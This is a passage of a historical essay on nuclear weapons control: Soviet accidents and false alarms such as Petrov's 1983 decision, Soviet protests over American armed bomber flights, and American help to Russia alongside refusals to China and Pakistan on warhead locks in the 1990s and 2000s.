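The support would have to come from the design, and a feature like the two-stage order could provide it. Suppose that a rogue launch needed both a false preliminary command and a false launch order, each with a one in 700 chance of happening in a given year. If they were independent, the chance of both would be about two in a million. But a single plotter in the General Staff or a single computer fault might produce both, and the yearly risk could then be close to one in 700. Podvig reports that the designers worked carefully and studied questions such as how many people should take part in the decision. Still, nobody can test a general staff's loyalty the way Sandia's engineers tested switches, by burning and crushing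 them.

In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent the command posts of the Strategic Rocket Forces an order to go on combat alert. Of about thirty posts, only one obeyed. The others decided that the order was an error and ignored it. Their response is reassuring to anyone worried about accidental war, but it also broke the "always" half of the always/never rule, because they could not have been certain that the order was false. An alert is also a long way from a launch, so we can't judge from this incident how close the system came to meeting that rule.

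The target also left out some of the worst dangers, because it covered unauthorized launches but not a launch ordered by misinformed leaders or a warhead in a burning submarine. Walske's American limits covered accidental detonation, so the two superpowers' tiny numbers on paper applied to different dangers.

### Accidents at sea and in silos

Most of the known Soviet accidents involved the navy. Three nuclear-armed submarines sank with 25 nuclear weapons between them, and there were many fires in port, though it is often unclear whether weapons were on board. In September 1977 a submarine at Vilyuchinsk, on the Kamchatka peninsula, was loading a ballistic missile with its warhead attached when a mistake damaged the missile's fuel tanks. The missile caught fire and exploded. The warhead landed in the water, and the navy recovered it undamaged. As late as December 2011 the submarine *Ekaterinburg*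 caught fire in dry dock, possibly with 16 missiles and 64 warheads aboard, though the Russian government has never confirmed this.

The Soviet rocket forces had two explosions of armed missiles in their silos, both in 1967, soon after they began deploying that type of missile. An official account says there were no others, which Podvig credits to better procedures. Crews installed the warhead only after the missile was in its silo and fueled, and when some missiles were kept in their silos past their service life for study, their warheads were removed first. High reliability theory predicts this kind of learning, but Podvig cannot say how far Soviet institutions learned from accidents in general, because no systematic Soviet study of accidents has come to light.

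### Three false alarms

On 13 January 1978 the commander at an early-warning radar station in the Soviet Far East ran the live computer in training mode to show a visiting senior Communist Party official how the system worked. He had not told his superiors. The training data depicted a missile attack from China, and the alarm went to every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army called it off about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land. Fourteen months later the system treated an American missile trajectory used for calibration as real. NORAD made a similar mistake with simulated data in November 1979, but secrecy kept the two sides from learning from each other.

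The best-known alarm came on the night of 26 September 1983. The Soviet warning satellites, which had entered service only the previous December, reported one missile launched from the United States and then several more. Equipment checks found no fault. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite control centre, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He reasoned that an American attack would involve more than a handful of missiles, and he knew the system was new and made mistakes. Investigators later found that its software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting.

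Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, judges that the alarm "could very easily" have led to nuclear war. Its researchers note that relations were at their worst in twenty years. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, killing all 269 people aboard, and Soviet leaders had been expecting an American attack, which made a warning of one easier to believe. The researchers also stress that Petrov was filling in for a sick colleague and that his engineering training made him question the computer. A more conventional officer might have confirmed the warning. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) says that the two countries "narrowly avoided" a nuclear war.

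Podvig praises Petrov's decision but thinks the danger was smaller. The alarm probably reached the General Staff automatically, as other alarms had, so its officers would have judged it for themselves. He found no evidence that they were ready to believe it or considered acting on it. If they had acted on it, the leaders could at most have sent the preliminary command, and would then have waited for explosions, which would not have come.

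The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The Chatham House researchers describe Petrov as having headed off a possible preliminary command, and they accept that the Soviet policy was probably not to launch on warning. The disagreement is therefore about what would have followed that command. Podvig's 2001 book weakens his case because it called launch on warning the main Soviet option, though it also conceded that there was almost no information about the command system. BDM's interviews also suggest that Soviet military leaders came to put more emphasis on launching on warning. But even in the book's version, radars had to confirm what the satellites had seen before the "missile attack" signal could go out, and the radars would have found nothing. Podvig's conclusion therefore holds even if he is wrong about the strategy.

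He may still be too reassuring about the preliminary command. By sending it, the leaders would have removed the main physical barrier against an unauthorised or mistaken launch during one of the tensest months of the Cold War. The conference call would also have included Yuri Andropov, the general secretary in September 1983, who took the possibility of an American surprise attack more seriously than any other recent Soviet leader.

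The third alarm came on 25 January 1995, when relations were much friendlier. Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. It was much bigger than earlier rockets from the same site, and on Russian radar it resembled an American submarine-launched missile. Norway had sent notice of the launch, but it seems not to have reached the radar's operators. The 1988 agreement on notifying ballistic missile launches did not cover scientific rockets. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear suitcase during the incident, a claim writers have often repeated. Podvig found no disinterested source for it, but found some evidence that officials demonstrated the suitcase to Yeltsin a day after the launch. The Chatham House researchers agree that it is unclear when Yeltsin became involved. Here too, according to Podvig,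 the most serious decision likely to follow was a preliminary command, and no account claims that anyone sent one.

His argument may apply less well to Russia today. Since 2020 Russian doctrine has included reliable data on a ballistic missile attack among the reasons for using nuclear weapons. In 2024 the government extended this to mass launches of aircraft and other weapons. Podvig suspects that the wording is partly meant to keep opponents uncertain, but he has no doubt that a real move to launch on warning would make false alarms more dangerous.

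### The two records compared

The Soviet Union did not keep armed bombers in the air, so it avoided the kind of accident that troubled American engineers most, such as the crashes at Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule. Its leaders also had more reason to wait after a warning, because they expected a war to follow a long crisis that would give them time to send warheads out. SAC, by contrast, kept a large force ready at all times.

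Some risks were greater on the Soviet side. The Soviet Union lost three nuclear-armed submarines, while the United States lost one, the *Scorpion*, in 1968. Soviet warning equipment was less reliable and gave less notice, because the Soviet Union had no radars near American territory to match the American ones at Thule. These two weaknesses partly offset each other, because Soviet officers distrusted their alarms and Soviet plans did not depend on believing them.

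The evidence for this comparison is very uneven. Podvig is fairly confident that the most serious Soviet incidents are known, which is reasonable for sunken submarines and exploded silos but much less so for the kind of fault that alarmed Sandia. Americans know about the thirty or so occasions when arming switches operated by mistake only because engineers recorded them and officials later released the records. No comparable Soviet record is available. The official history of the 12th Main Directorate mentions no accidents with short-range weapons, although the directorate moved very large numbers of them by rail. Its men may have been exceptionally careful, or they may have kept their accidents to themselves.

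American suspicions of Soviet control were therefore partly right. Soviet land-based weapons were probably under tighter peacetime control than American ones in the early 1960s. But McNamara was right to worry about Cuba. The warheads there were out of their depots and had no locks, so Moscow's ban on using them depended on the obedience of the officers on the island. The short-range weapons were especially dangerous because a unit facing an American landing would have had a strong reason to fire them.

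Soviet control of nuclear weapons was weakest at sea, a problem the Americans seem to have overlooked. Four Soviet submarines sent towards Cuba each carried a nuclear torpedo, which navy rules left in the crew's hands. On 27 October 1962 American warships dropped small explosive charges to make one of them, the B-59, surface. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, said many years later that the captain had lost touch with Moscow and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo, before he and two other officers discussed it and decided to surface. Other submariners have disputed his account. If Orlov was right, this was the closest anyone came during the crisis to the unauthorised launch that the coded locks were meant to prevent.

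### The complaint about American bombers

The Soviet government also accused the United States of carelessness. In November 1957, after American newspapers reported that bombers with hydrogen bombs were constantly in the air, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said that such flights could start a war by accident. His colleagues soon added that a pilot might go mad or misunderstand an order, or that radar operators might mistake a routine flight for an attack. The prime minister, Nikolai Bulganin, complained that American officers on the spot could decide for themselves whether to begin military action. In May 1958, after an American aircraft had recently dropped a bomb on South Carolina by accident, Khrushchev suggested that if it had exploded, the Americans might have taken it for a Soviet attack. Carlson gave the same warning at Sandia the following year.

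On 18 April 1958 Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, asked the UN Security Council for "urgent measures" against American flights towards Soviet frontiers. The council voted on 2 May (UN Security Council, *Eight Hundred and Seventeenth Meeting*, 1958). Ten members supported an American proposal for an international inspection zone in the Arctic, but the Soviet Union vetoed it. Only the Soviet Union voted for its own resolution, which called on the Americans to stop the flights. Henry Cabot Lodge, the American delegate, said that Moscow merely wanted to keep American bombers on the ground, where they would be "sitting ducks for a surprise attack". He took the veto as proof that the Soviets did not believe their own complaint.

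Lodge's argument does not quite work, because inspectors in the Arctic could have given warning of a surprise attack but could not have stopped a pilot from misunderstanding an order or a bomber from crashing. Eisenhower's (1958) *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* likewise offered the inspection zone as a way to calm fears of "massive surprise attack". The Soviet Union had complained about accidents, and the United States replied with a measure against deliberate war. Yet the month before the complaint, according to an editorial note from the U.S. State Department, Eisenhower had privately worried that the Soviets might misread a single American overflight as the start of a nuclear war.

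There is good evidence that the complaint was also propaganda. The Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *Soviet Propaganda on the Nature of the Nuclear War Threat* (1958) summarizes American monitoring of Soviet radio. In the 21 weeks before Gromyko's protest, Moscow broadcast 119 commentaries on the flights, three of them to Soviet listeners. In the two weeks from the protest it broadcast 249, 15 of them to Soviet listeners. By June the campaign had almost stopped, although the flights continued. The main audience was plainly in Western Europe and other countries under the flight paths.

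But the danger was real, whatever the motive for talking about it. Soviet commentators ignored Western assurances that the bombs were not armed, and the Goldsboro crash later showed that those assurances meant little. After the Thule crash, the Politburo approved a protest note, *Memorandum from the Government of the USSR* (1968), which cited a press report that four of a bomb's five switches had operated in January 1961. The note asked who could guarantee that the next accident would not cause an explosion and set off "a whole chain of irreversible events". Sandia's own reviewers could not have given that guarantee. The Soviet government was also complaining about a practice it avoided itself, though this may have owed as much to the limits of its bomber force as to caution. Washington had ended the armed flights by the time the note was ready, but in April a second note, *Directive Sent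 to the Soviet Ambassador, Washington* (1968), still condemned the "criminal practice".

### Expecting an attack

In private, Soviet leaders and officers seem to have worried less about American accidents than about an American decision to attack. Nearly all the officials BDM interviewed said they had thought the United States was preparing for a first strike. They even took the weak protection of American missile silos as evidence, reasoning that if the missiles could not survive an attack, the Americans must intend to fire first. The weak protection could also have been explained by poor design. The interviews took place years after the events, and retired officers had reasons to present Soviet plans as defensive, but documents from the time support their account on this point.

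In 1981 Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that their main task was "not to miss" enemy preparations for a nuclear strike. The National Security Archive (2018) has published his speeches and other papers on the resulting operation, known as RYaN from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". By 1983 KGB stations abroad had orders to watch for signs such as changes in blood bank supplies and the activities of church leaders. Many of these were very poor indicators of an attack, and Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence, privately warned against being misled by them. The operation shows that the KGB was concentrating on detecting a planned attack rather than on drunk or careless American officers.

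In January 1983 Andropov told the West German politician Hans-Jochen Vogel that the man at the nuclear button "could be a drunken American sergeant or a drug addict". Andropov was trying to persuade the West Germans to refuse new American missiles, so he may have chosen the remark for its audience, like the broadcasts of 1958, and not purely because he distrusted American control of the weapons.

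Fear of attack was strongest in the KGB. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. The Soviet rocket forces went on higher alert, and their commanders followed the exercise closely. Viktor Yesin, who was then at their headquarters, recalled that they knew it was an exercise but could not completely rule out a real strike. Danilevich said that the General Staff had never felt an immediate threat, and that the KGB exaggerated what it did not understand. Dmitry Ustinov, the defence minister, expressed more concern in public, writing soon afterwards that NATO's exercises were becoming hard to tell from preparations for a real attack.

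Soviet planners made some allowance for American mistakes. Khromov told Podvig that the leaders might not have retaliated against a single missile, or even a single nuclear explosion, presumably because they would have taken it for an accident. Kennedy's 1962 threat over Cuba made no such allowance. The more patient Soviet policy depended on leaders being able to believe that the Americans had made a mistake. The General Staff's procedures still allowed for waiting in 1983, but Andropov had spent two years telling his intelligence officers to look for a surprise attack.

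## American help for Russia and refusal to China in the 1990s

When the Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991, it left nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. For thirty years Americans had mostly feared what Soviet leaders might order, but now they feared that the guards, train crews and technicians who looked after the weapons would go unpaid, and that somebody would steal or sell a warhead. American officials also doubted China's control of its weapons in the 1990s. They spent heavily to help Russia but gave China very little of the help it asked for.

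### Paying to secure a former enemy's weapons

Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress in late 1991 to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million helping the Soviet Union move, store and destroy its weapons. Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin formalized the arrangement in June 1992. Both presidents took risks that Russia Matters (2017) calls "almost implausible", because the United States would pay institutions that had aimed their weapons at it.

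Viktor Mikhailov, soon to be Russia's minister of atomic energy, had come to Washington while the bill was still in Congress. He mainly wanted emergency equipment and containers for plutonium. In May 1992 Sandia showed Russian visitors armoured blankets that could stop a bullet from reaching a warhead. Later deliveries included railway cars and tools for accident teams. By the end of 1996 the last warheads in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had gone back to Russia.

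Americans mostly doubted Russia's ability to control its nuclear weapons and material, since few thought that Yeltsin meant to attack them. The fear was justified for nuclear material, because thieves did take small amounts of weapons-usable uranium and plutonium from Russian sites in the early 1990s. It was less justified for complete warheads, since no theft of one has come to light and the 12th Main Directorate kept custody of them throughout the Soviet collapse.

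### The first Russian admissions

Russian officers were at first reluctant to admit any weakness and insisted that their depots were secure. They found it easier to accept help with transport, where the threat came from outside. They had the most trouble discussing theft by their own people. In the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (2023), a collection of memories from both sides, Olga Vorontsova of the weapons institute at Sarov describes the insider terrorist as "absolutely unthinkable in the Soviet Union". General Yevgeny Maslin, who ran the 12th Main Directorate, came to worry about insiders, including embittered former employees.

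The weapon designers were more willing to talk. Rady Ilkaev, also from Sarov, recalled that the 1986 Chernobyl disaster had convinced most of them that rules and discipline were not enough, and that they needed technical safeguards that relied less on people. He thought the Americans were ahead in this. In December 1992, on the sidelines of a meeting at Los Alamos, the Russians asked for a private talk about taking warheads apart. They said the work was going to plan but some problems might slow it, which was a cautious way of asking for help.

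The Los Alamos physicist Paul White passed this on to Washington and heard nothing back. David Nokes of Sandia remembered an American bureaucracy "geared to preventing collaboration", in which many officials still saw Russia as the enemy. With the State Department's permission, the laboratories went ahead under a temporary scheme that Sandia paid for from its weapons budget. By September 1993 they had 40 small projects under way with Russian colleagues, worth $500,000 in all.

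The U.S. and Russian governments signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange (WSSX) agreement in December 1994. The preamble to the *Agreement Between the Government of the United States of America* (1994) states their shared belief that a warhead accident "could lead to severe consequences". As in the 1971 agreement, neither government had to say that its own warheads were more likely to have an accident, but this time engineers would meet and compare methods.

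### Talking about warheads without describing them

American and Soviet scientists had learned to work together without revealing weapon secrets in 1988, when each side measured the yield of a nuclear test at the other's site. The Russians worried that the American measuring cables would also pick up electromagnetic signals that revealed details of the bomb. Evgeny Avrorin, scientific director of Russia's second weapons laboratory, recalled that it was hard even to state the concern without disclosing the secret. The two sides agreed to filter out the high-frequency part of the signal, which was not needed to measure the yield.

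In the later exchanges, the two sides also shared only what each task required. Under the rules for the scientific work, published by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023), participants could work only on unclassified topics and were to avoid direct applications to warheads. Mikhailov told the veteran designer Arkady Brish that he could explain broad approaches in his American lectures but should not go into detail. The early workshops also reassured Russian security officers, who saw the scientists talk without breaking any rules.

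Much of the cooperation concerned containers, vehicles, fire, lightning and emergency teams rather than the warhead itself. Only one workshop, at Sarov in June 2000, covered the most delicate subject, the safety of dismantling warheads. There the Americans described a solvent that removes high explosive stuck to other parts of a warhead, and a Russian specialist said the United States "has given us a gift". The American delegation went home confident that Russian dismantlement procedures were as rigorous as its own.

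TOBOS, a project whose Russian initials stand for technologies for the safety of hazardous systems, involved the Russian military more than any other. It grew out of a Russian system for monitoring the condition of a warhead inside its closed container. Sandia had built a similar system, so each side tested the other's, and both worked. Such a monitor can show that a warhead is present and undisturbed while revealing little about its design. The 12th Main Directorate then offered Defence Ministry sites near St Petersburg for trials in storage, on trucks and on trains. Its offer to test equipment developed with Americans was a considerable change, because it had begun the decade defending its record. Russian engineers later installed some of the technology at military facilities.

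The exchange faded in the following decade. By 2003 funding and the range of permitted topics were shrinking, and lawyers on both sides worried about liability. The Russians disliked depending on American funds and needed them less as their institutes recovered. The agreement ran for ten years from June 1995, though some accounts date the end of the work to 2007. Even at the exchange's height, each side limited what it would show the other. SIPRI observed that American and Russian monitoring measures covered many parts of the two nuclear complexes, with the "conspicuous exception of warhead facilities".

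### China's troubled years and its request for locks

American doubts about China's control of its nuclear weapons dated back to the political violence of the Cultural Revolution. In early 1967 Wang Enmao, the military commander in Xinjiang, reportedly threatened to seize China's nuclear test base at Lop Nor if Beijing did not restrain the radicals who were attacking him. He did not carry out the threat, and the reports of it came from outside China, which was then a closed country. But the threat was credible because he had troops nearby and outsiders knew of no locks on the weapons.

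Kulacki (2015), in *Red Guards and Nuclear Missiles*, corrected a well-regarded American journalist who had written that Red Guards, the young militants of the Cultural Revolution, launched a nuclear missile over populated areas. China did fire one in October 1966, but as an official test. Although the flight was dangerous, it is evidence of how much risk the leadership accepted, not of a loss of control.

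The best first-hand account of what followed is Siegfried Hecker's *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and has long argued for such cooperation, so his judgement of its value is not neutral. He recounts that Harold Agnew, one of the two consultants who had studied locks for Congress in 1960, visited Lop Nor as a private citizen in 1982, and his hosts asked for American help with permissive action links. The Energy Department refused, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade it. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted.

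The killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 renewed American worries about who would control China's nuclear weapons if the state faltered. They also delayed a planned visit to Lop Nor, which Los Alamos staff and an Energy Department intelligence official made in June 1990. By one count, Americans from the weapons laboratories made nine visits to China's nuclear establishment between 1990 and 1999. The Chinese showed them a great deal, despite knowing that three of the five visitors in 1990 worked on foreign intelligence. Physics Today's *The Chinese nuclear tests, 1964–1996* attributes the hospitality mainly to "a simple yearning for scientific respect". Hecker adds that the Chinese also wanted to learn how American laboratories worked.

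### What the Americans found in 1994

Hecker went to China in March and October 1994, expecting something like the turmoil he had seen in Russia, but he found the weapons complex orderly, though poor and isolated. Nothing he saw contradicted the staff's claim to a good safety record. At a civilian nuclear institute in Beijing, however, he found safety and security practices "lax or non-existent".

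The warheads themselves worried him more. In a paper for the Energy Department that May, he and his colleagues concluded that China had designed its weapons for reliability and kept them safe by careful handling. The weapons did not seem to be one-point safe, so an accident that set off the explosive might have produced a nuclear yield. They also did not seem to contain insensitive high explosive. The Americans inferred this from conversations and could not inspect a warhead. If they were right, Chinese warheads resembled some of the older American types that troubled Sandia, though China did not fly its warheads on alert.

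Chinese scientists told Hecker that they needed a few more nuclear tests for safety improvements before a test ban. This was partly true. China said that its last test, in July 1996, had demonstrated insensitive high explosive. But the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang found that a test in October 1994, carried out during Hecker's visit without his knowledge, was used to prove the principles of a smaller, more advanced warhead.

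Hecker's hosts said they were particularly interested in working on the built-in safety and security of weapons, and he recommended the subject to Washington as one of four to start with. The State Department restricted the programme to non-proliferation and the safeguarding of nuclear material. Officials from six agencies supervised every contact. They worried about Chinese espionage and about possible Chinese help to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. The two sides still managed to demonstrate a complete system for protecting nuclear material at the Beijing institute in June 1998, but the weapon designers had lost most of their direct contact with one another.

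### The Cox Report

In 1995 a Chinese informant gave the CIA documents showing that China held secret information about American warheads, including the W88 on the Trident submarine missile. A House of Representatives committee under Christopher Cox took up the matter in 1998. In a report completed in January 1999, it concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American weapons and could use it in its own. Two months later the *New York Times* reported a breach at Los Alamos, and the government dismissed a scientist there, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors never charged him with spying, and he eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling secret information.

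A panel of specialists under Admiral David Jeremiah reached a more careful view that April. It agreed that China had obtained secrets by espionage and had probably sped up its work, but thought Chinese designers had more likely used the information to guide their own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also asked for a separate assessment of the laboratory contacts, noting their possible value for safety and command and control. Few people in Congress took notice. American agencies discouraged further contact, and the Chinese government ended its dealings with the Energy Department's laboratories.

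In January 2004 Hecker tried to revive the cooperation. Hu Side, the former head of the Chinese weapons laboratory, was willing, but General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw the weapons programme, wanted a letter stating that the earlier work had been "legal" and "mutually beneficial". Linton Brooks, the American official in charge of the nuclear weapons complex, could get agreement only on "legal", because officials in the Bush administration would not accept that the United States had benefited.

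Hu explained privately that the general would not give way because the two conditions would have cleared the names of the men China had honoured as creators of its bomb. Many Chinese people had believed the Cox Report, and even friends and relatives wondered whether these men had stolen the bomb.

### Chinese control today

Researchers outside China know broadly how the country controls its nuclear weapons, but few details. Only the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party's top military body, can order their use. In peacetime a specialised unit stores most of the warheads in a central complex in Shaanxi province, away from the missile brigades. This resembles Soviet practice in the early 1960s, except that the Chinese unit belongs to the same service as the missiles.

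No public evidence settles whether all Chinese warheads have coded locks. In a 1994 paper, Hecker suggested that Russia might have helped with them, but he also found that Chinese and Russian weapons laboratories had worked together mainly on science and hardly at all on safety and security. The question is becoming more pressing as China builds up its silo-based missiles and its missile submarines, because distance and separate custody protect a warhead in a mountain depot but not one in a silo or on a submarine at sea.

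The Chinese government expresses confidence in the safety of its arsenal without giving evidence. Its statements to conferences on the Non-Proliferation Treaty mention strict management and technical measures against accidental and unauthorised launch but do not describe them. Its November 2025 white paper on arms control repeats that China will never use nuclear weapons first and keeps only the minimum force it needs. These assurances address distrust of China's intentions but have no bearing on whether a submarine crew could fire without an order.

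### Ding's explanation

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding begins his account of such cases with the device itself. Early PALs were simple enough for an official to share the idea in a speech, as John McNaughton did in 1962. Later PALs sit deep inside the warhead, disable it after repeated wrong codes, and must work with its other safety devices.

Helping another country with a lock of that kind takes more than a description. The recipient's engineers would need to explain how their warhead fires and where someone could bypass a lock. The helpers would have to draw on experience that nobody has fully written down, and in doing so might reveal how to defeat American locks. Ding concludes that engineers can work together this way only after long contact has taught them what they can safely discuss and whom they can trust.

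The Russian case supports his claim about contact. Participants repeatedly traced the warhead exchange to the joint tests of 1988 and the work on containers, and in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapons*, Nokes and White regretted that a new generation was not forming such relationships. The case supports his claim about devices inside the warhead much less, because the engineers mostly avoided them. Russia already had its own locks, and TOBOS succeeded partly because the monitor stayed outside the weapon. China had asked for help with devices inside the warhead, which was harder to give.

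### Three other explanations

Another explanation is that governments may refuse help because voters and legislators would punish them for assisting an enemy. The events of 1994 provide a fair test, since the same administration and laboratories dealt with both countries, and Charles Curtis, the Energy Department's under secretary, backed cooperation with each. Russia got a broad programme and China a narrow one before the engineers had time to learn whether they could trust each other. Officials feared Chinese spying, and after Tiananmen few politicians wanted to defend closer ties with Beijing's weapons designers. The Cox Report then made the political risk so great that even a sympathetic official could not write one sentence about mutual benefit. Fear of political punishment therefore explains the break with China better than the nature of the device does, although the two are connected,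 since politics determines whether engineers get the years of contact that Ding thinks they need.

The legal explanation is weaker. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers to give anyone nuclear weapons or control of them, or to help states that are not nuclear powers make them. But the treaty counts China as a nuclear power because it tested a bomb before 1967, and giving China a lock would not give it control of an American weapon. The same treaty did not stop the United States from signing the warhead exchange agreement with Russia. American secrecy law was a more serious obstacle because it restricts the sharing of weapon design information. This obstacle is greater for more complex devices, which fits Ding's theory.

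The last possible explanation is a concern from the 1960s that giving a rival locks would encourage it to disperse its warheads. In the 1990s this applied far more to China, which kept its warheads in storage, than to Russia, which already had thousands on alert. It would explain why the United States helped Russia and refused China. However, Hecker describes officials worrying about espionage and proliferation, and does not mention this concern. China has since begun to raise the readiness of its forces even though the United States withheld the locks.

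The Americans also weighed the dangers differently in the two cases. In Russia, theft seemed an immediate risk and attack a remote one, so they thought that paying for Russian security would make the United States safer. They suspected weaknesses in China's control of its arsenal too, but they were more afraid of what China would do with anything it learned. Doubts about a rival's control of its weapons can be a reason to help, provided that distrust of its intentions does not outweigh them.

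### Pride on both sides

Pride also affected what each country would accept. Roger Hagengruber, the Sandia vice president who had paid for the first projects, told his staff to treat the Russians with respect and avoided any talk of having won the Cold War. Vorontsova thought the early contacts had helped assure her colleagues that neither side had a critical advantage in its designs. Russian specialists could then take advice as equals. Chinese scientists had conducted fewer tests, had older equipment and had more to learn, so Americans could more easily see any exchange as either giving China knowledge or letting China steal it.

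General Qian's conditions show that pride blocked help, though it was pride in Chinese scientists' achievements more than in the safety of China's weapons. American pride also played a part, since the general asked only for an acknowledgement that both countries had gained. Pakistan also had more than one motive when it later refused American locks.

A clearer example of confidence in one's own control came in 2004, when Hecker began raising nuclear terrorism with his Chinese colleagues. They replied that it was not a problem in China and regarded it as a largely foreign danger. They changed their minds only after several visits and accounts of the 11 September attacks and of nuclear material that the Soviets had left at a test site in Kazakhstan. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, Chinese agencies worked with the Energy Department to improve protection at eleven facilities holding radioactive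 material near the venues. The civilian cooperation later produced a training centre outside Beijing, which opened in 2016. According to NTI (2026), official work on nuclear security between the two governments has since broken down. NTI brought American and Chinese experts together at the centre in July 2026 to keep an unofficial discussion going.

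## Pakistan's arsenal as seen from Washington, Delhi and Islamabad

China asked the United States for locks for its nuclear weapons and did not get them. In Pakistan's case, both the American and Pakistani governments had reasons not to want American locks on Pakistani weapons. Pakistan first tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, about two weeks after India's series of tests. The two countries have fought several wars since 1947, mostly over Kashmir, and generals have ruled Pakistan for more than thirty years. American officials therefore worried about another war and about who would hold Pakistan's weapons if its government fell.

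### Why Washington worried

In October 1999 General Pervez Musharraf, the head of the army, overthrew the elected prime minister. The coup showed that civilians could not control the army. It was weaker evidence that the weapons were insecure, because the army held them before, during and after the coup. A struggle within the army would have been much more dangerous.

In August 2001 two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood and Chaudhry Abdul Majeed, met Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan and talked about nuclear weapons. Mahmood had held a senior post in the plutonium programme, though neither man could supply a warhead and neither seems to have been a weapon designer. Pakistan had evidently not kept a close watch on scientists like them after they retired.

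The third worry was Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist who had built up Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant. Over many years he and his associates sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Musharraf pardoned him at once. The government said that Khan had acted without its authority, but many outsiders doubt this. If the government was telling the truth, it had failed to control one of its most important nuclear officials. If senior officers had approved the sales, the problem was their intentions, which tighter control from the top would not have fixed.

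These were specific reasons for concern, and similar problems in the United States would have alarmed Americans. But they involved people, knowledge and equipment, and a coded lock on a warhead would not have prevented any of them.

### Fences but no locks

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush's administration began a secret programme to help Musharraf protect Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Sanger and Broad (2007), in *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms*, put its cost at almost $100 million over six years. The money paid for fences, intrusion sensors, detectors for nuclear material and training, among other things. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, describes the aid as an attempt to repeat the success of the Nunn-Lugar programme in the former Soviet Union. The Pakistani programme was much smaller, though Pakistan also had far fewer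 weapons to protect.

The administration debated whether to add PALs to Pakistan's weapons but decided that it could not, according to a *New York Times* passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *No PALs For Paks* (2007), although the United States had helped France and Russia with sensitive aspects of nuclear security. The main obstacle was legal, and it was more serious than in China's case because Pakistan does not count as a nuclear power under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Helping with the inside of a Pakistani warhead could therefore look like forbidden help in making one. Harold Agnew, who had criticised the refusal to help China, argued publicly in 2007 that withholding such technology made the world more dangerous.

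Pakistani officials feared that an American lock might contain a hidden "kill switch" that would let Washington disable their weapons, and that American questions were meant to draw out details of the arsenal. The news agency AFP reported in 2007 that Pakistan still refused to let American experts into its nuclear sites. The United States therefore had little means of checking how well its equipment worked. For a time, secrecy kept the programme out of public debate in both countries. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Times's Three-Year Silence on Pakistan's Nukes* (2007) questioned why the New York Times had waited three years to report the aid. The paper had held the story at the White House's request.

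Pakistan had some grounds to fear a kill switch. *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) cites reports that the Pentagon had drawn up plans to remove Pakistan's weapons if the government lost control of them. A country that suspects its helper of planning to take its weapons has good reason to keep the helper's hardware out of them. The case also fits Ding's theory that complex locks are hard to share without long contact between engineers, but the engineers never got far enough to test it.

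Such suspicion can make weapons less secure. Jeffrey Goldberg and Marc Ambinder, the journalists who described the American plans in 2011, also wrote that Pakistan was moving nuclear components, and sometimes weapons, in ordinary vans without visible guards, partly to hide them from the United States. Pakistani officials rejected the report, and outsiders cannot check it. If the report was right, American planning for a loss of control had made the weapons and components easier to steal.

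### How Pakistani officials describe their own control

Under a system set up in 2000, Pakistan's National Command Authority sets nuclear policy and would decide on any use of the weapons. The prime minister chairs it, and its members include ministers and the heads of the armed forces. The Strategic Plans Division, a military body, serves as its staff and looks after the weapons. Feroz Hassan Khan, a former director in the division, called it "incomparable to any other nuclear-armed state" because a single organisation handles planning, budgets, storage, arms control and the movement of all nuclear forces.

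Samar Mubarakmand, who had run the complex that develops Pakistan's missiles, made the most concrete claim. He said in 2013 that workers keep each warhead as three or four parts in three or four different places, "assembled only at the eleventh hour". If so, a thief would need to rob several sites, and an accident in storage could hardly cause a nuclear explosion. The arrangement resembles the earliest American and Soviet practice, and it is safer than any protection Sandia could offer for a complete bomb. Pakistani officers also say they have their own coded locks but have not described them in detail.

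Such statements are hard to verify. Kristensen and colleagues note that the Pakistani government has never disclosed the size of its arsenal, which they estimate at about 170 warheads, and that most details come from retired officials speaking for themselves. Mubarakmand had left his post when he spoke, and he was describing peacetime conditions.

Wartime would be different, largely because of weapons like the Nasr, a short-range missile that Pakistan built to stop an Indian armoured thrust. General Khalid Kidwai, who ran the Strategic Plans Division for many years, said Pakistan developed it in response to Indian talk of a quick conventional attack. Commanders would have to assemble and disperse the Nasr early, because it would be useless on the battlefield if its warhead were in pieces far away. In 2024 Kidwai spoke proudly of Pakistan's "operationally ready nuclear capability". He and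 Mubarakmand may both be right if assembly takes only hours, but then the protection Mubarakmand described would last only until a crisis became serious.

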